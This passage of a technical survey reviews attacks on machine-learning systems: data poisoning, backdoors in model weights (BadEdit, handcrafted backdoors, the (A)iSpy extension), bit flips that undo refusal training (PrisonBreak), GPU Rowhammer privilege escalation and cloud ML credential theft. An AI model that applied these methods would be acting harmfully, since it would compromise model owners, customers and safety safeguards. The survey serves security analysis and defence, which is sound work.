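Stealing the other user's question is harder because the graph can't copy the original text at that point, so Küchler and colleagues pushed the model towards repeating the question in its answer. Across 100 text samples and one choice of wording, this worked for 88% to 100% of samples with the best layer in each of three models, but for as few as 7% with a badly chosen layer. The attacker can't choose who shares a batch, so the method suits indiscriminate eavesdropping better than spying on a particular person.

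This attack lets someone who is only permitted to write to a model read other people's data. Küchler and colleagues don't report accuracy tests of the dormant model, but their design doesn't change its calculations until the trigger appears.

They also wrote a program that traces whether one user's data can reach another user's answer, and ran it on 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 free of such leaks for the input sizes tested and found leaks in 269. The leaks were unintentional and came from a common way of compressing numbers. The results for the remaining 1,050 files were inconclusive.

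### From altered features to new weights

The attacks so far do not change the model's weights, but an altered feature can also change them the next time the system trains. Open Data Hub describes a feature store that serves both training and inference, and Feast's *Serving Data for Production AI* lists fraud detection among the uses of such a store. Someone who can write to both the live and the historical features can affect current scores and the next model's weights.

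No one seems to have published an experiment that tampers with a feature store itself. Judging by the fraud model, the effect would probably depend on which features the attacker changes.

If the attacker raises $\sigma$ from 200 to 800 for every payment, past and future, each $z$ shrinks to a quarter of its old size. At the next training run, the model can compensate by learning $w=6$ instead of 1.5, which returns its scores to what they were (unless the training method penalises large weights). But if the bank then discovers the false scale and restores it to 200 without retraining, the model will refuse every payment above 233 euros, because its new weight was learned from the false scale.

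An attacker can do lasting harm by rewriting only the stored amounts of past frauds so that they look like everyday purchases. The training data then no longer links large payments to fraud, and $w$ falls to around zero or below. If the bank validates the new model on data from the same store, the false records will make the wrong weights look correct. The training job then saves the model with its own legitimate permissions, as in the attack path through a feature store that Bitton and colleagues' program found.

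*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) separates ways to corrupt training data by the access each requires. An attacker may alter the stored data, or alter it just before the training program uses it, which leaves no changed copy to inspect. An attacker with no access to other people's data can still submit examples to a system that collects them for retraining. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes tampering just before use, in which the attacker controls the step that randomly flips, crops or otherwise varies training images, and plants a backdoor through those variations while the stored images stay clean.

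Outsiders can also change a model's weights through retraining, but they have less freedom. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* studies detectors that learn from new transactions every week or two. The attacker varies the size and number of fraudulent payments so that the detector gradually learns to accept them, and in some tests the detector caught almost none of them. This attacker has to make real payments and can't edit the bank's records.

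*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) explains that an attacker may know which feature values would mislead a malware detector and still be unable to build a working program that has them. Write access to the stored features would remove this obstacle, because the attacker could enter the values directly. The attacker might still be unable to change the labels, which often come from another source. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) treats attacks that change the features but leave the labels correct as a separate type.

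An attacker can also interfere with training after the features have arrived. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models. In their scenario, the victim installs the extension to make training faster, and it runs with the victim's ordinary user rights. It can read and change the gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight.

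The attacker also contributes one training image with an invisible mark. When the extension recognises the mark, it strengthens that image's effect on the weights and replays it in later rounds. This backdoor worked more than 97% of the time on three image datasets. Rahaman and colleagues say that poisoning without such an extension typically requires altering 5% to 10% of the training data. The training job itself writes the corrupted weights, so if it signed the weights file, the signature would be valid.

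The same extension can steal information without opening a network connection. It reads the training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), and hides them in the weights or in the finished model's answers. An accomplice who downloads the model or sends it certain questions can then recover the settings. Rahaman and colleagues recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried.

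## Experiments on altered weights and GPU memory

An attacker can change a model's weights directly, either in the stored file or in the memory of the GPU that runs it. Sometimes changing a single bit is enough. The attacks on tokenizers, templates and graphs left the weights alone, and the (A)iSpy extension needed a training job to write them.

### What one bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit $s$ gives the sign, five bits give an exponent $e$ from 0 to 31, and ten bits give a fraction $f$ from 0 to 1,023. Apart from some special cases at the two ends of the exponent's range, the weight is

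$$w=(-1)^s\cdot 2^{\,e-15}\cdot\left(1+\frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

For a weight of 0.5, $s=0$, $e=14$ (01110 in binary) and $f=0$. Flipping one bit gives very different results depending on the bit:

| Bit flipped | New weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

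Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. The exception is a weight between 1 and 2, which becomes infinite or NaN (not a number). Every weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in that position, and trained weights are mostly well below 1, so an attacker could use almost any weight in the model. The opposite flip, from 1 to 0, is possible only in a weight of 2 or more, and it usually does less harm because it shrinks the weight to almost nothing.

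A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A weight of 32,768 makes one input outweigh all the others in the sum, and the later layers then work with meaningless values.

### Choosing which bits to flip

A weight that large is easy to find, and it may also crash the program. *SBFA* (2025) therefore searches for flips that leave a weight within the normal range for its layer. It ranks these flips by how strongly the model's errors depend on each weight. One such flip made Qwen, Llama and Gemma language models score below random guessing on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

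Other researchers have looked for bit flips that do something more useful to an attacker than breaking the model. *PrisonBreak* (2025) made language models comply with requests they would normally refuse, using at most 25 flips. *TFL* uses fewer than 50 flips to change a model's answers to prompts the attacker chooses, with little effect on its answers to unrelated questions.

An attacker can also run up a customer's costs while the answers stay mostly sensible. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The study found that a handful of experts become active mainly when the model is about to end its answer. If the router stops selecting those experts, the model tends to keep writing until it reaches its length limit, and a customer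 who pays by the token pays for the extra text.

The researchers first switched experts off by hand to see how strong the effect could be. Across four models, switching off an average of fewer than four experts made answers about 60 times as long. Part of that increase comes from the choice of tests. Two of the four datasets ask the model to classify a text, which takes a word or two, and the limit was 1,024 tokens, so these answers could grow by a much larger factor than long ones. In one of these tests, a DeepSeek model's output grew about 380-fold, roughly the increase from an answer of under three tokens to the limit.

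Lin and colleagues then looked for bits in the router's weights that would have the same effect. The search took about 16 seconds per expert because it reused stored intermediate results instead of rerunning the whole model for each bit.

All these searches require an exact copy of the weights, which an attacker can download if the model is open but would have to steal before tampering with a proprietary one. The searches also don't provide a way to get write access to the chosen bits.

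### Editing the weights file

An attacker who can write to the stored file doesn't need to limit how many bits they change. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors in image models by changing the weights directly, without any training on poisoned examples. They found neurons that the model hardly needs for ordinary inputs, adjusted their weights so that they responded strongly to a trigger, and strengthened their connections to the answer the attacker wants. The trigger worked more than 96% of the time across four datasets.

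*BadEdit* (2024) similarly alters language models, using a technique developed for correcting single facts in a trained model to tie a trigger to an answer of the attacker's choice. The attack needed only 15 examples and had success rates of up to 100%, with little effect on other inputs.

*BadEdit* also reports that its backdoors survive later fine-tuning. In Ring and Divyanshu's experiment on the security-camera model, clean training completely removed the backdoor in the weights. The two experiments used different models and different ways of planting the backdoor, but an operator can't count on further training to remove a backdoor.

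Neither study includes a break-in, and neither do the experiments on tokenizers and templates. The owner can check for an edit to the stored file by comparing the file with a good copy. A change in the serving program's memory does not alter the file and lasts only until the program reloads the weights.

### Changing memory by reading it

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which hold the weights in DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that ordinary computers use. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row often, about every 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card.

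Reading any part of a memory row activates the whole row, and each activation slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. This effect is called Rowhammer.

The attacking program reads only its own memory, so the system has no forbidden request to refuse. Those reads can change data in a neighbouring row of memory, which may belong to someone else. Tidjon and Khomh classify access as none, read or write. The program's access to the victim's weights is "none", yet it can still change one, though it can't read the weight or choose the new value.

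Security researchers have known of Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a separate graphics card. (This Lin is Chris Lin of the University of Toronto, who also led two of the later studies, and not the Lin of the Groundhog paper.)

The researchers had to get past a defence in the memory that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000 it seems to track 16 rows in each bank, or section of a memory chip, because bits flipped only when the program hammered at least 17 rows. A row also needed at least 12,300 activations within one refresh period. After about 30 hours of hammering in each of four banks, they found eight bits that would flip.

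The attack on a model assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, which some cloud systems allow. The attacker first finds a weak cell in its own memory, then frees the block containing it just before the victim's program requests memory. A memory manager common in machine learning reuses freed blocks immediately, so the victim's weights are placed over the weak cell. The attacker then hammers the nearby rows.

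The researchers tried four of the eight flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit. Either one alone cut every model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The most accurate model had started at 80%. The other two flips changed bits in the fraction and shifted accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

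These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with the weak memory cell holding a bit of a different weight each time. An attacker needs far fewer attempts, since after eight with one of the harmful flips, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average.

The attack failed with 32-bit weights because the top exponent bit is in the last of the four bytes, and none of the eight flips fell there. Lin and colleagues expected to find a suitable flip with more searching, which is very likely given that later work found far more flips.

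GPUHammer can break a model without targeting a particular weight, so it's much less demanding than the targeted searches. In later measurements, it flipped about 16 bits per gigabyte of memory. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, so at that rate only about 250 of its 128 billion bits would lie on weak cells. An attacker who needs to flip one particular bit has to move the model in memory until that bit lies on a weak cell that flips in the right direction. An attacker who needs to flip 25 particular bits has to get all 25 onto such cells at once, unless they have enough freedom to choose bits that suit the card or to move parts of the model separately.

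### From one flip to the whole machine

In GPUBreach, the attacker avoids this problem by targeting permissions instead of weights. A program on a GPU refers to its data by virtual addresses, and the card uses a page table to look up the physical memory location for each one. A program can't reach memory that its page table doesn't list. The GPU's driver, the privileged software on the host computer that controls the card, writes these tables and stores them in the same GPU memory as other data.

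Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found a way to place one of the page tables for an attacker's program on a memory row with a cell prone to bit flips. A bit flip in that table redirects one of the program's addresses, and the researchers arranged for it to point to another of the program's page tables. The program could then write its own page-table entries and use them to access all the memory on the GPU.

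This is a clear case of elevation of privilege, because an attacker who starts with permission to run ordinary programs on the card gains the ability to read and write every other program's data there. It also makes the attacks in the targeted bit-flip studies more practical, since an attacker with full write access can change all the bits a search selects without needing a weak memory cell at each location.

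The researchers first used the new access to copy the memory of a GPU running a language model with roughly 16 gigabytes of weights, which took about a minute and a half. From simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of the numbers in each layer, they could tell whether the model came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma family. The right family always scored highest, with at least 0.97 out of 1, although Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2.

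The researchers didn't rebuild a working model from the copy, and the models were already public. An attacker would have to sort the raw memory into layers, which is easier when the architecture is known. The test shows that the weights can be read, and turning them into a usable copy seems to require fairly little extra work. In another test, the researchers recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each time.

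To damage a model, the researchers changed cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that does the matrix arithmetic for many models, rather than the model's weights. Like the weights, the library's code sits in GPU memory while it runs. The researchers searched its 5,436 branch instructions, where the program decides what to do next, for one they could change to ruin the results without causing a crash. Trying branches at random for 24 hours found none. Disabling large blocks of code first, then smaller and smaller ones, found one in under two hours.

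| Image model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after changing one branch |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.68% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.20% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.28% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.90% | 0.10% |

The paper's introduction rounds the 0.1% accuracy down to 0%, but guessing would also give 0.1%. Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy, which is true only in that its cause is hard to find. Anybody who looked at the answers would see at once that the model was broken, but a check of the weights would find nothing wrong, and users can't normally inspect the code on the GPU. The same write access would presumably allow less noticeable changes, such as a backdoor, but the researchers didn't try one.

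The attack can also reach the host computer's memory, because a page-table entry on the GPU can point there as well as to the GPU's own memory. The usual protection is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that, when on, restricts the GPU to the areas of memory that the host sets aside for it. These areas include buffers that the GPU and its driver use to exchange messages.

Write access to those buffers was enough to gain full control of the machine, because NVIDIA's driver trusted their contents on the assumption that only the card's own protected components could write to them. The attacker wrote a message with a false length, which made the driver copy too much data and overwrite part of its own memory. This let the attacker change a value in the operating system's kernel, which gave the attacker's program root privileges. The driver acted as a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler.

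This last step requires the attacker to know certain addresses inside the operating system, which the researchers assume another known technique has revealed. GPUBreach also requires the card's error correction to be off. The conference's reviewers pointed out that the team had demonstrated the full chain, from real bit flips to root access, on only one card. The driver flaws don't depend on the GPU model, however, and the researchers confirmed that part of the attack on two other cards with simulated flips.

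In a machine-learning system, root access to the host matters more than access to anything on the GPU. An attacker with root can open any file the machine can and take the tokens of any service account attached to the machine. If that account can write to the model registry, the attacker can also replace the stored model.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other teams reached the host in the same year by similar means, with attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. The attacks differ mainly in which level of the page table they corrupt (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). GDDRHammer corrupts the last level, which holds the locations of the data. GeForge corrupts the directory one level up, which holds the locations of the page tables, so the attacker can point it to a forged table. According to Wan, in *GeForge*, a single bit flip is enough to gain read and write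 access.

GDDRHammer hammered the rows on both sides of the target and produced about 95 bit flips per bank on the A6000, compared with GeForge's two. GeForge extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a much cheaper gaming card, and produced 1,171 flips on it. Both give an attacker full access to the host's memory, but only if the IOMMU is off. GPUBreach is more dangerous in that respect because it bypasses the IOMMU.

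### Defeating error correction

A single bit flip has no effect if the card corrects it. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that are used to detect and repair errors in memory. NVIDIA's workstation cards appear to add 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data. Any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored bits are still closest to the right combination, so the card can restore it. Two flips can leave them halfway between two valid combinations, so the card can detect the error but not correct it. Three flips may leave them one bit away from a wrong combination, and the card then miscorrects the data by flipping a fourth bit.

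In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. ECC stopped all four attacks described so far, because they produced too few bit flips for two to occur close together. But ECC on these cards takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and many systems run without it. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable card types with ECC off by default.

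*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest Toronto attack, which produces far more flips than the earlier ones. Those attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows meant to divert the memory's own defence. The researchers found that this defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh commands, so a program can hammer the rows that cause flips much harder in between. They also stopped the GPU from merging repeated requests for the same row, a behaviour they believe had weakened GeForge.

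| Attack | Flips per bank on the A6000 | What the attacker changes | Does ECC stop it? | Does the IOMMU protect the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | A weight | Yes | Attack stays on the card |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Page directory | Yes | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Page table | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Last-level page table | Yes | Yes |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Page table | Not always | Against double flips only |

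The paper's headline claim is "500X to 23,500X more bit flips" than earlier attacks, but both figures compare the A5000, the weakest card in the new tests, with earlier results from the A6000. On the A6000 itself, GPUThor still produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. With ECC off, an attack modelled on GPUBreach took about a minute on each of four cards. The same attack had taken almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's method, nearly all of it spent looking for a usable flip.

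Press accounts disagree about what happens with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives an ordinary program root on four cards with ECC enabled. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, writing for the security company Kaspersky, calls it "partially effective". (Root here is the writer's surname.)

The paper supports the second description. The researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider gave no way to turn it on. In four banks of the A6000, they produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected without reporting an error. The triple flip was in a usable location, and they used it to gain root access even with the IOMMU on.

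They could also use 26 of the 94 errors that the card detected. After such an error the card stops all its programs, but only about 10 milliseconds later, and until then a program can still use the corrupted page table. If the IOMMU is off, the program has time to overwrite its own record of its privileges in host memory, which takes less than a millisecond. The researchers say the IOMMU is often off by default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The GPUBreach route through the driver takes too long to finish before the card stops the program.

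An attacker can become root on an A6000 with both protections on, but this depends on one triple flip, and another A6000 may not have a usable one. On the A5000, the researchers found two triple flips with ECC off. These would probably get past ECC too, but nobody has tested this. Preparing the attack with ECC on took four days of hammering, compared with seconds with it off. The researchers assumed the attacker had sole use of the card during that time. The final stage took less than two minutes.

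Crashing the card is much easier. Each error that ECC can't correct stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The researchers caused about one such error an hour on the A6000. At the repair times typical of cloud machines, this would keep the card out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Turning on ECC therefore makes theft and tampering much harder, but gives the attacker a way to deny service.

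GPUThor gains root access on the host but doesn't go on to change a model. GPUHammer is the only one of the five attacks for which the evidence here includes a change to a model's weights. GPUBreach changed the library that does the model's arithmetic.

### NVIDIA's advice and data-centre memory

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026, about four months after the researchers reported GPUThor. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised the guidance for the institutions that supply the machines. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, now together with the IOMMU. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, to review who shares each card, and to use its data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

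According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. That is right for double flips, but the triple flip on the A6000 got through. Monitoring error counts also has limits, because a wrong correction after a triple flip is counted as an ordinary corrected error, and Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Operators should still watch it, because an attacker searching for usable flips will usually cause many errors first.

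Several measures would deal with the cause more directly. The driver could keep page tables in a separate part of memory, away from rows that users can hammer, and check every value it reads from the card. New memory chips could count the activations of each row. Runtime checks for changed weights would catch GPUHammer's flips, but not a change to the arithmetic library.

Researchers have produced bit flips on the RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. All are from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020 and 2021, and all use GDDR6 memory. But Lin and colleagues got no flips on the A10, a data-centre card of the same generation with the same type of memory, or on any of the newer cards they tried, such as the L4 and L40.

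The largest models mostly run on cards with a different type, high-bandwidth memory or HBM, which stacks the chips on top of each other. No one in the Toronto series has flipped a bit in it. GPUHammer failed on an A100 and GPUThor on an A30. (The Groundhog experiments ran on A100 cards, so the researchers presumably changed the bits in software.)

This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests were narrow. On the A30, the researchers hammered one gigabyte of memory with patterns they had developed for GDDR6. On the A100, GPUHammer tested only four banks, with a much weaker method. HBM isn't immune in principle, since other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test bench after about 20,000 activations. Lin and colleagues suggest that the A100's memory may tolerate more hammering or have a better defence. Its chips also have built-in error correction, which could hide single flips.

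Newer data-centre cards, such as the H100, also have built-in correction. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it turn it on automatically. Attackers have got past built-in correction in the main memory of ordinary computers by causing several flips at once. The Toronto papers include no tests on the H100 or any Blackwell card, so they don't show whether this would work on those cards.

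## Security research on cloud machine-learning platforms

A commercial cloud platform may run an attacker's code under an account with far wider rights than the attacker has, so the attacker may not need a hardware flaw to gain those rights. Security companies have found versions of this problem on the machine-learning platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

### How a job gives away its account's credentials

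Suppose a data scientist at the bank is allowed to submit training jobs but not to open the storage that holds the finished models. The platform runs the data scientist's container on a machine with a service account attached. Code in the container can get the account's token from the metadata server and either use it there or send it to an outside computer. If the account has access to the model storage, the data scientist can use the token to open it.

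Nothing has malfunctioned here. A training platform has to run code that its customers write, and that code needs credentials to read its data. The trouble comes from the difference between two sets of permissions. Let $P_u$ be what the user may do and $P_s$ what the service account may do. Some tokens also have scopes, which restrict the services they work with, so let $T$ be everything that the token's scopes allow. By submitting a job, the user gains

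$$(P_s\cap T)\setminus P_u,$$

which is everything that the account and the scopes both allow and that the user could not do before. A platform can shrink this set by narrowing the account or the scopes, or by accepting jobs only from users who already have the account's rights.

The researchers work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have a reason to stress the worst case. They also generally ran their tests in their own projects. But the cloud vendors have mostly disputed whether the behaviour is a flaw, rather than whether the attacks work.

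### ModeLeak

In November 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ModeLeak*, which describes two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. Google has since fixed both.

The researchers began the first attack with only the permission to create custom training jobs. They submitted a container that gave them remote control of the machine it ran on, which let them act as the Custom Code Service Agent, the default account for training code. This account could create storage buckets in the customer's project, and could read, write to or delete any bucket there. It could also open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and download some of Google's private container images, which the researchers' original account could not download.

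An intruder with write access to all of a project's storage could alter training data, preprocessing files or saved weights. Unit 42 reports listing, reading and exporting data, but not changing a model. Overwriting a saved model might not affect one already in use, because Google kept copies of deployed models in a separate project that it managed. The change would presumably take effect when somebody next deployed the file.

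In the second attack, the researchers stole those copies. The attacker publishes a model that opens a remote connection when it starts, and someone at the victim company deploys it. Unit 42 acted as both attacker and victim in a test project. The account that ran the model had read-only access, and every attempt to create, change or delete something failed.

The account could read far more than its own model. The researchers listed the groups of machines in the Google-managed project, found models that other teams had deployed there, and copied their container images. They then found storage buckets with the files of every deployed model. For fine-tuned language models, the buckets held the adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model. Google's console doesn't let customers export these language models, so an attacker could use the malicious model to copy adapters that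 their owner couldn't export from the console.

A stolen adapter is less useful to a thief than a whole model because it works only with the base model it was trained for. If that base model is proprietary, the thief would need to steal it too. The ordinary models could be used without a separate base model.

Read-only access protects the bank's stored models from tampering, but ModeLeak shows that a hijacked serving program can still steal any model its account can read. That may be a single model or, if the account can read the whole project, every model in it.

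### Agents and Ray clusters on Vertex AI

In January 2026, researchers at the security company XM Cyber described two more routes to Google's service agents. The first, described in *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), starts with permission to update an AI agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, which hosts customers' agents. An agent's tools can contain any Python code, so the researchers hid a remote connection in a currency-conversion tool. Once the tool was called, they took the token of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the default account for these agents.

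Shparaga and Hasson needed no storage permission to do this, because Agent Engine accepted code from a public bucket in another account. The token let them read every storage bucket in the project, and every chat session and stored memory. It also allowed every other action on memories, so an attacker could probably plant false ones that change an agent's later answers without changing its weights. Shparaga and Hasson describe only reading memories.

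The second route requires even less access, only Vertex AI's Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only. It involves Ray, an open-source library for spreading machine-learning work over many computers. Google runs Ray clusters for its customers, and anyone with the Viewer role could open a cluster's page in Google's console and follow a link to a root command line on the cluster's main machine. From there they could take the token of the Custom Code Service Agent, the same account as in ModeLeak's first attack, and read and write the project's storage and BigQuery data.

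Fourteen months after ModeLeak, the account still had broad storage rights when it ran a Ray cluster, despite any changes Google had made in response.

The Custom Code Service Agent can issue tokens for other service accounts, some of which may have more permissions. The token's scopes exclude this ability, so it is in $P_s$ but not in $T$. When Shparaga and Hasson tested the token, Google refused the request.

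In *Double Agents*, published on 31 March 2026, Unit 42 researchers described deploying their own agent on Agent Engine with a tool that returned its account's credentials to any caller. The returned token's scopes included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. The scopes alone gave no access, because the account had no permissions for those services by default. They would start to matter if an administrator later gave the account such a permission.

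Both teams list the same four storage permissions for this account, all of them for listing or reading. By default, a malicious agent could therefore copy any file in the customer's project, including models and their training data, but could not change any of them.

The credentials also let Unit 42 into parts of Google's own systems. The researchers downloaded restricted container images with the code of the agent service and found the names of other images they hadn't known about. In a Google-managed project they found the agent's deployment files, including a file that stores its code in a format that can run commands when a program loads it. Someone able to alter that file might get a lasting backdoor into the agent. Unit 42 did not test this, and it describes only read access to that project.

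If the account could have altered Google's production images, one customer's malicious agent might have infected other customers' agents. Unit 42 raised this with Google, which replied that its controls prevent the service agent from changing those images and can't be overridden. Unit 42 doesn't describe trying to bypass these controls.

In response to Unit 42, Google also revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It changed how developers deploy agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work, and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Google had told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything.

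### Chatbots that share a program

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers can add short pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to the instructions that guide a conversation. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains how an attacker with permission to edit one chatbot's instructions could take control of every chatbot in the same project that used Code Blocks.

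All these chatbots ran their Code Blocks in the same Google-managed container, and any block could overwrite the file containing the program that executed them. The researchers used a Code Block to replace this program with their own version, which could read whole conversations and send them to an outside server. It could also make a chatbot give a fixed reply, such as a request to log in again, which the customer would take for the model's answer.

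An attacker could then restore the original Code Block so the console looked normal while the altered program kept running. Google's logs did not record the overwrite.

In the researchers' own project, this attack changed the decision logic without changing any weights. It resembles the tampered chat templates, which also change a model's apparent output. But Fogel and colleagues assumed an attacker who could publish a tampered file, whereas Varonis started with a limited permission on a live platform and showed how an attacker could use it to make the change.

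The researchers obtained a service account token from the container's metadata service, but the account had few privileges. Their exploit relied on a writable file that several chatbots shared, so a narrower account would not have stopped them. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before then.

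An earlier Dialogflow flaw, which Tenable reported in 2025, required no foreign code. A user who could edit a chatbot's tools could point one at a Google address and have it log in as the Dialogflow service agent. The chatbot would then start cloud programs that the user had no permission to start, making the service agent a confused deputy.

### Azure and the scripts in storage

In 2025, researchers at Orca Security reached a privileged account on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning without having permission to submit jobs. Each workspace has a storage account, which holds the scripts that start pipeline steps. The researchers gave a test user permission only to read and write in that storage account.

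The test user replaced the script for a pipeline step that prepares text for a classifier, a form of feature extraction. On its next scheduled run, the pipeline ran the new script, which fetched a password-like secret from the workspace's vault and printed it in a log. The test user could read the log because it was in the same storage account.

How much more an attacker could gain depended on the identity of the machine that ran the job. When Orca gave the machine an identity with rights over another vault, outside the workspace, the script could open that vault too. Single sign-on, which was on by default, gave an attacker the most access. Code that didn't specify an identity received a token for the person who had created the machine. In the test, that person was an Owner of the whole Azure subscription, the unit in which a company manages its cloud resources. The script used the token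 to make the test user an Owner too.

Zhang and colleagues warned about attackers with elevated access to feature extraction. In its test, Orca used feature extraction to gain higher privileges. The replacement script controlled the whole step, so it could presumably have changed the features instead of printing a secret, but Orca did not try this.

Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended, because it considers access to the storage account equivalent to access to the machine. It added this to its documentation. It also changed the platform to run a snapshot of each step's code, so later edits in storage no longer affect existing jobs. Orca says this "essentially fixes the vulnerability". Microsoft has promised to turn single sign-on off by default in a future version.

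Notebooks in the same storage have a similar weakness. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, from January 2025, describes adding a hidden block of code to a colleague's notebook. When the colleague runs the whole notebook, the block can obtain a token for the colleague or for the machine's identity. If the notebook runs on a schedule, the block runs without any action by the colleague.

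NetSPI also found that users with the Reader role, which should only let them view a workspace, could retrieve the keys to its storage account and use them to write to the notebooks. Microsoft promptly fixed this, and seems to have considered it a flaw, but it seems to have accepted as part of the design that users who can write files can also run code. Microsoft did class a separate 2025 flaw in Azure ML Compute as elevation of privilege through "improper authorization", according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities.

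### SageMaker and AgentCore

A malicious model on Google's platform could only read data, but a similar model on Amazon SageMaker could also write it. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reports that SageMaker's quick setup created a default role that could list, read and write files in every storage bucket in the customer's account.

Aqua made a model with a code file that SageMaker runs automatically when it loads the model. The user in the test had switched off a setting that lets models from Hugging Face run their own code. The file still ran, because the setting applies to Hugging Face's library and not to SageMaker.

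The model's code searched the account for buckets belonging to AWS Glue, Amazon's data-preparation service, and inserted a backdoor into the Glue scripts it found. The next Glue job to run one of those scripts would send its credentials to the attacker. The logs showed that the backdoor was in every Glue bucket in the test account. Aqua also describes how an attacker could go from Glue to full control of the account by altering the templates that administrators use to set up new resources.

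AWS narrowed the default roles, so a new SageMaker role covers only the buckets that the setup process creates. It emailed customers who already had the broader roles and told them to narrow those themselves, so a role created before the change may still be unchanged. AWS said at the same time that its services were "operating as expected".

Another attack on SageMaker notebooks would work even with a narrower default role. AWS checks the `PassRole` permission only when someone assigns a role to the notebook. Grzelak reports in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* that a user who can stop, edit and restart an existing notebook can give it a new start-up script, which runs with the notebook's role. Because the user never assigned the role, AWS doesn't check whether they were entitled to it. Grzelak expects the same gap wherever someone can change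 a program's code after an administrator has given it a role.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, also makes a role's credentials available to code inside its virtual machines. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, an attacker with one permission can read the credentials of any AgentCore role without having to persuade the model to do anything. According to Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, anyone allowed to call a custom code interpreter (a tool that runs code for an agent) can in effect use the interpreter's role. The "Sandbox" setting blocks many Amazon services but allows several storage operations.

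### What the researchers changed

| Route | Starting point | What the attacker gains | Read or write | Parameter changed in the test? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI training job | Permission to create custom jobs | All storage and BigQuery data in the project | Both | No | Fixed |
| Vertex AI malicious model | A user deploys the attacker's model | All deployed models and adapters | Read | No | Fixed |
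| Agent Engine, XM Cyber | Permission to update an agent | All storage, chats and memories | Read for storage, both for memories | No | "Working as intended" |
| Ray on Vertex AI | Viewer role | Root on the cluster; storage and BigQuery data | Both | No | "Working as intended" |
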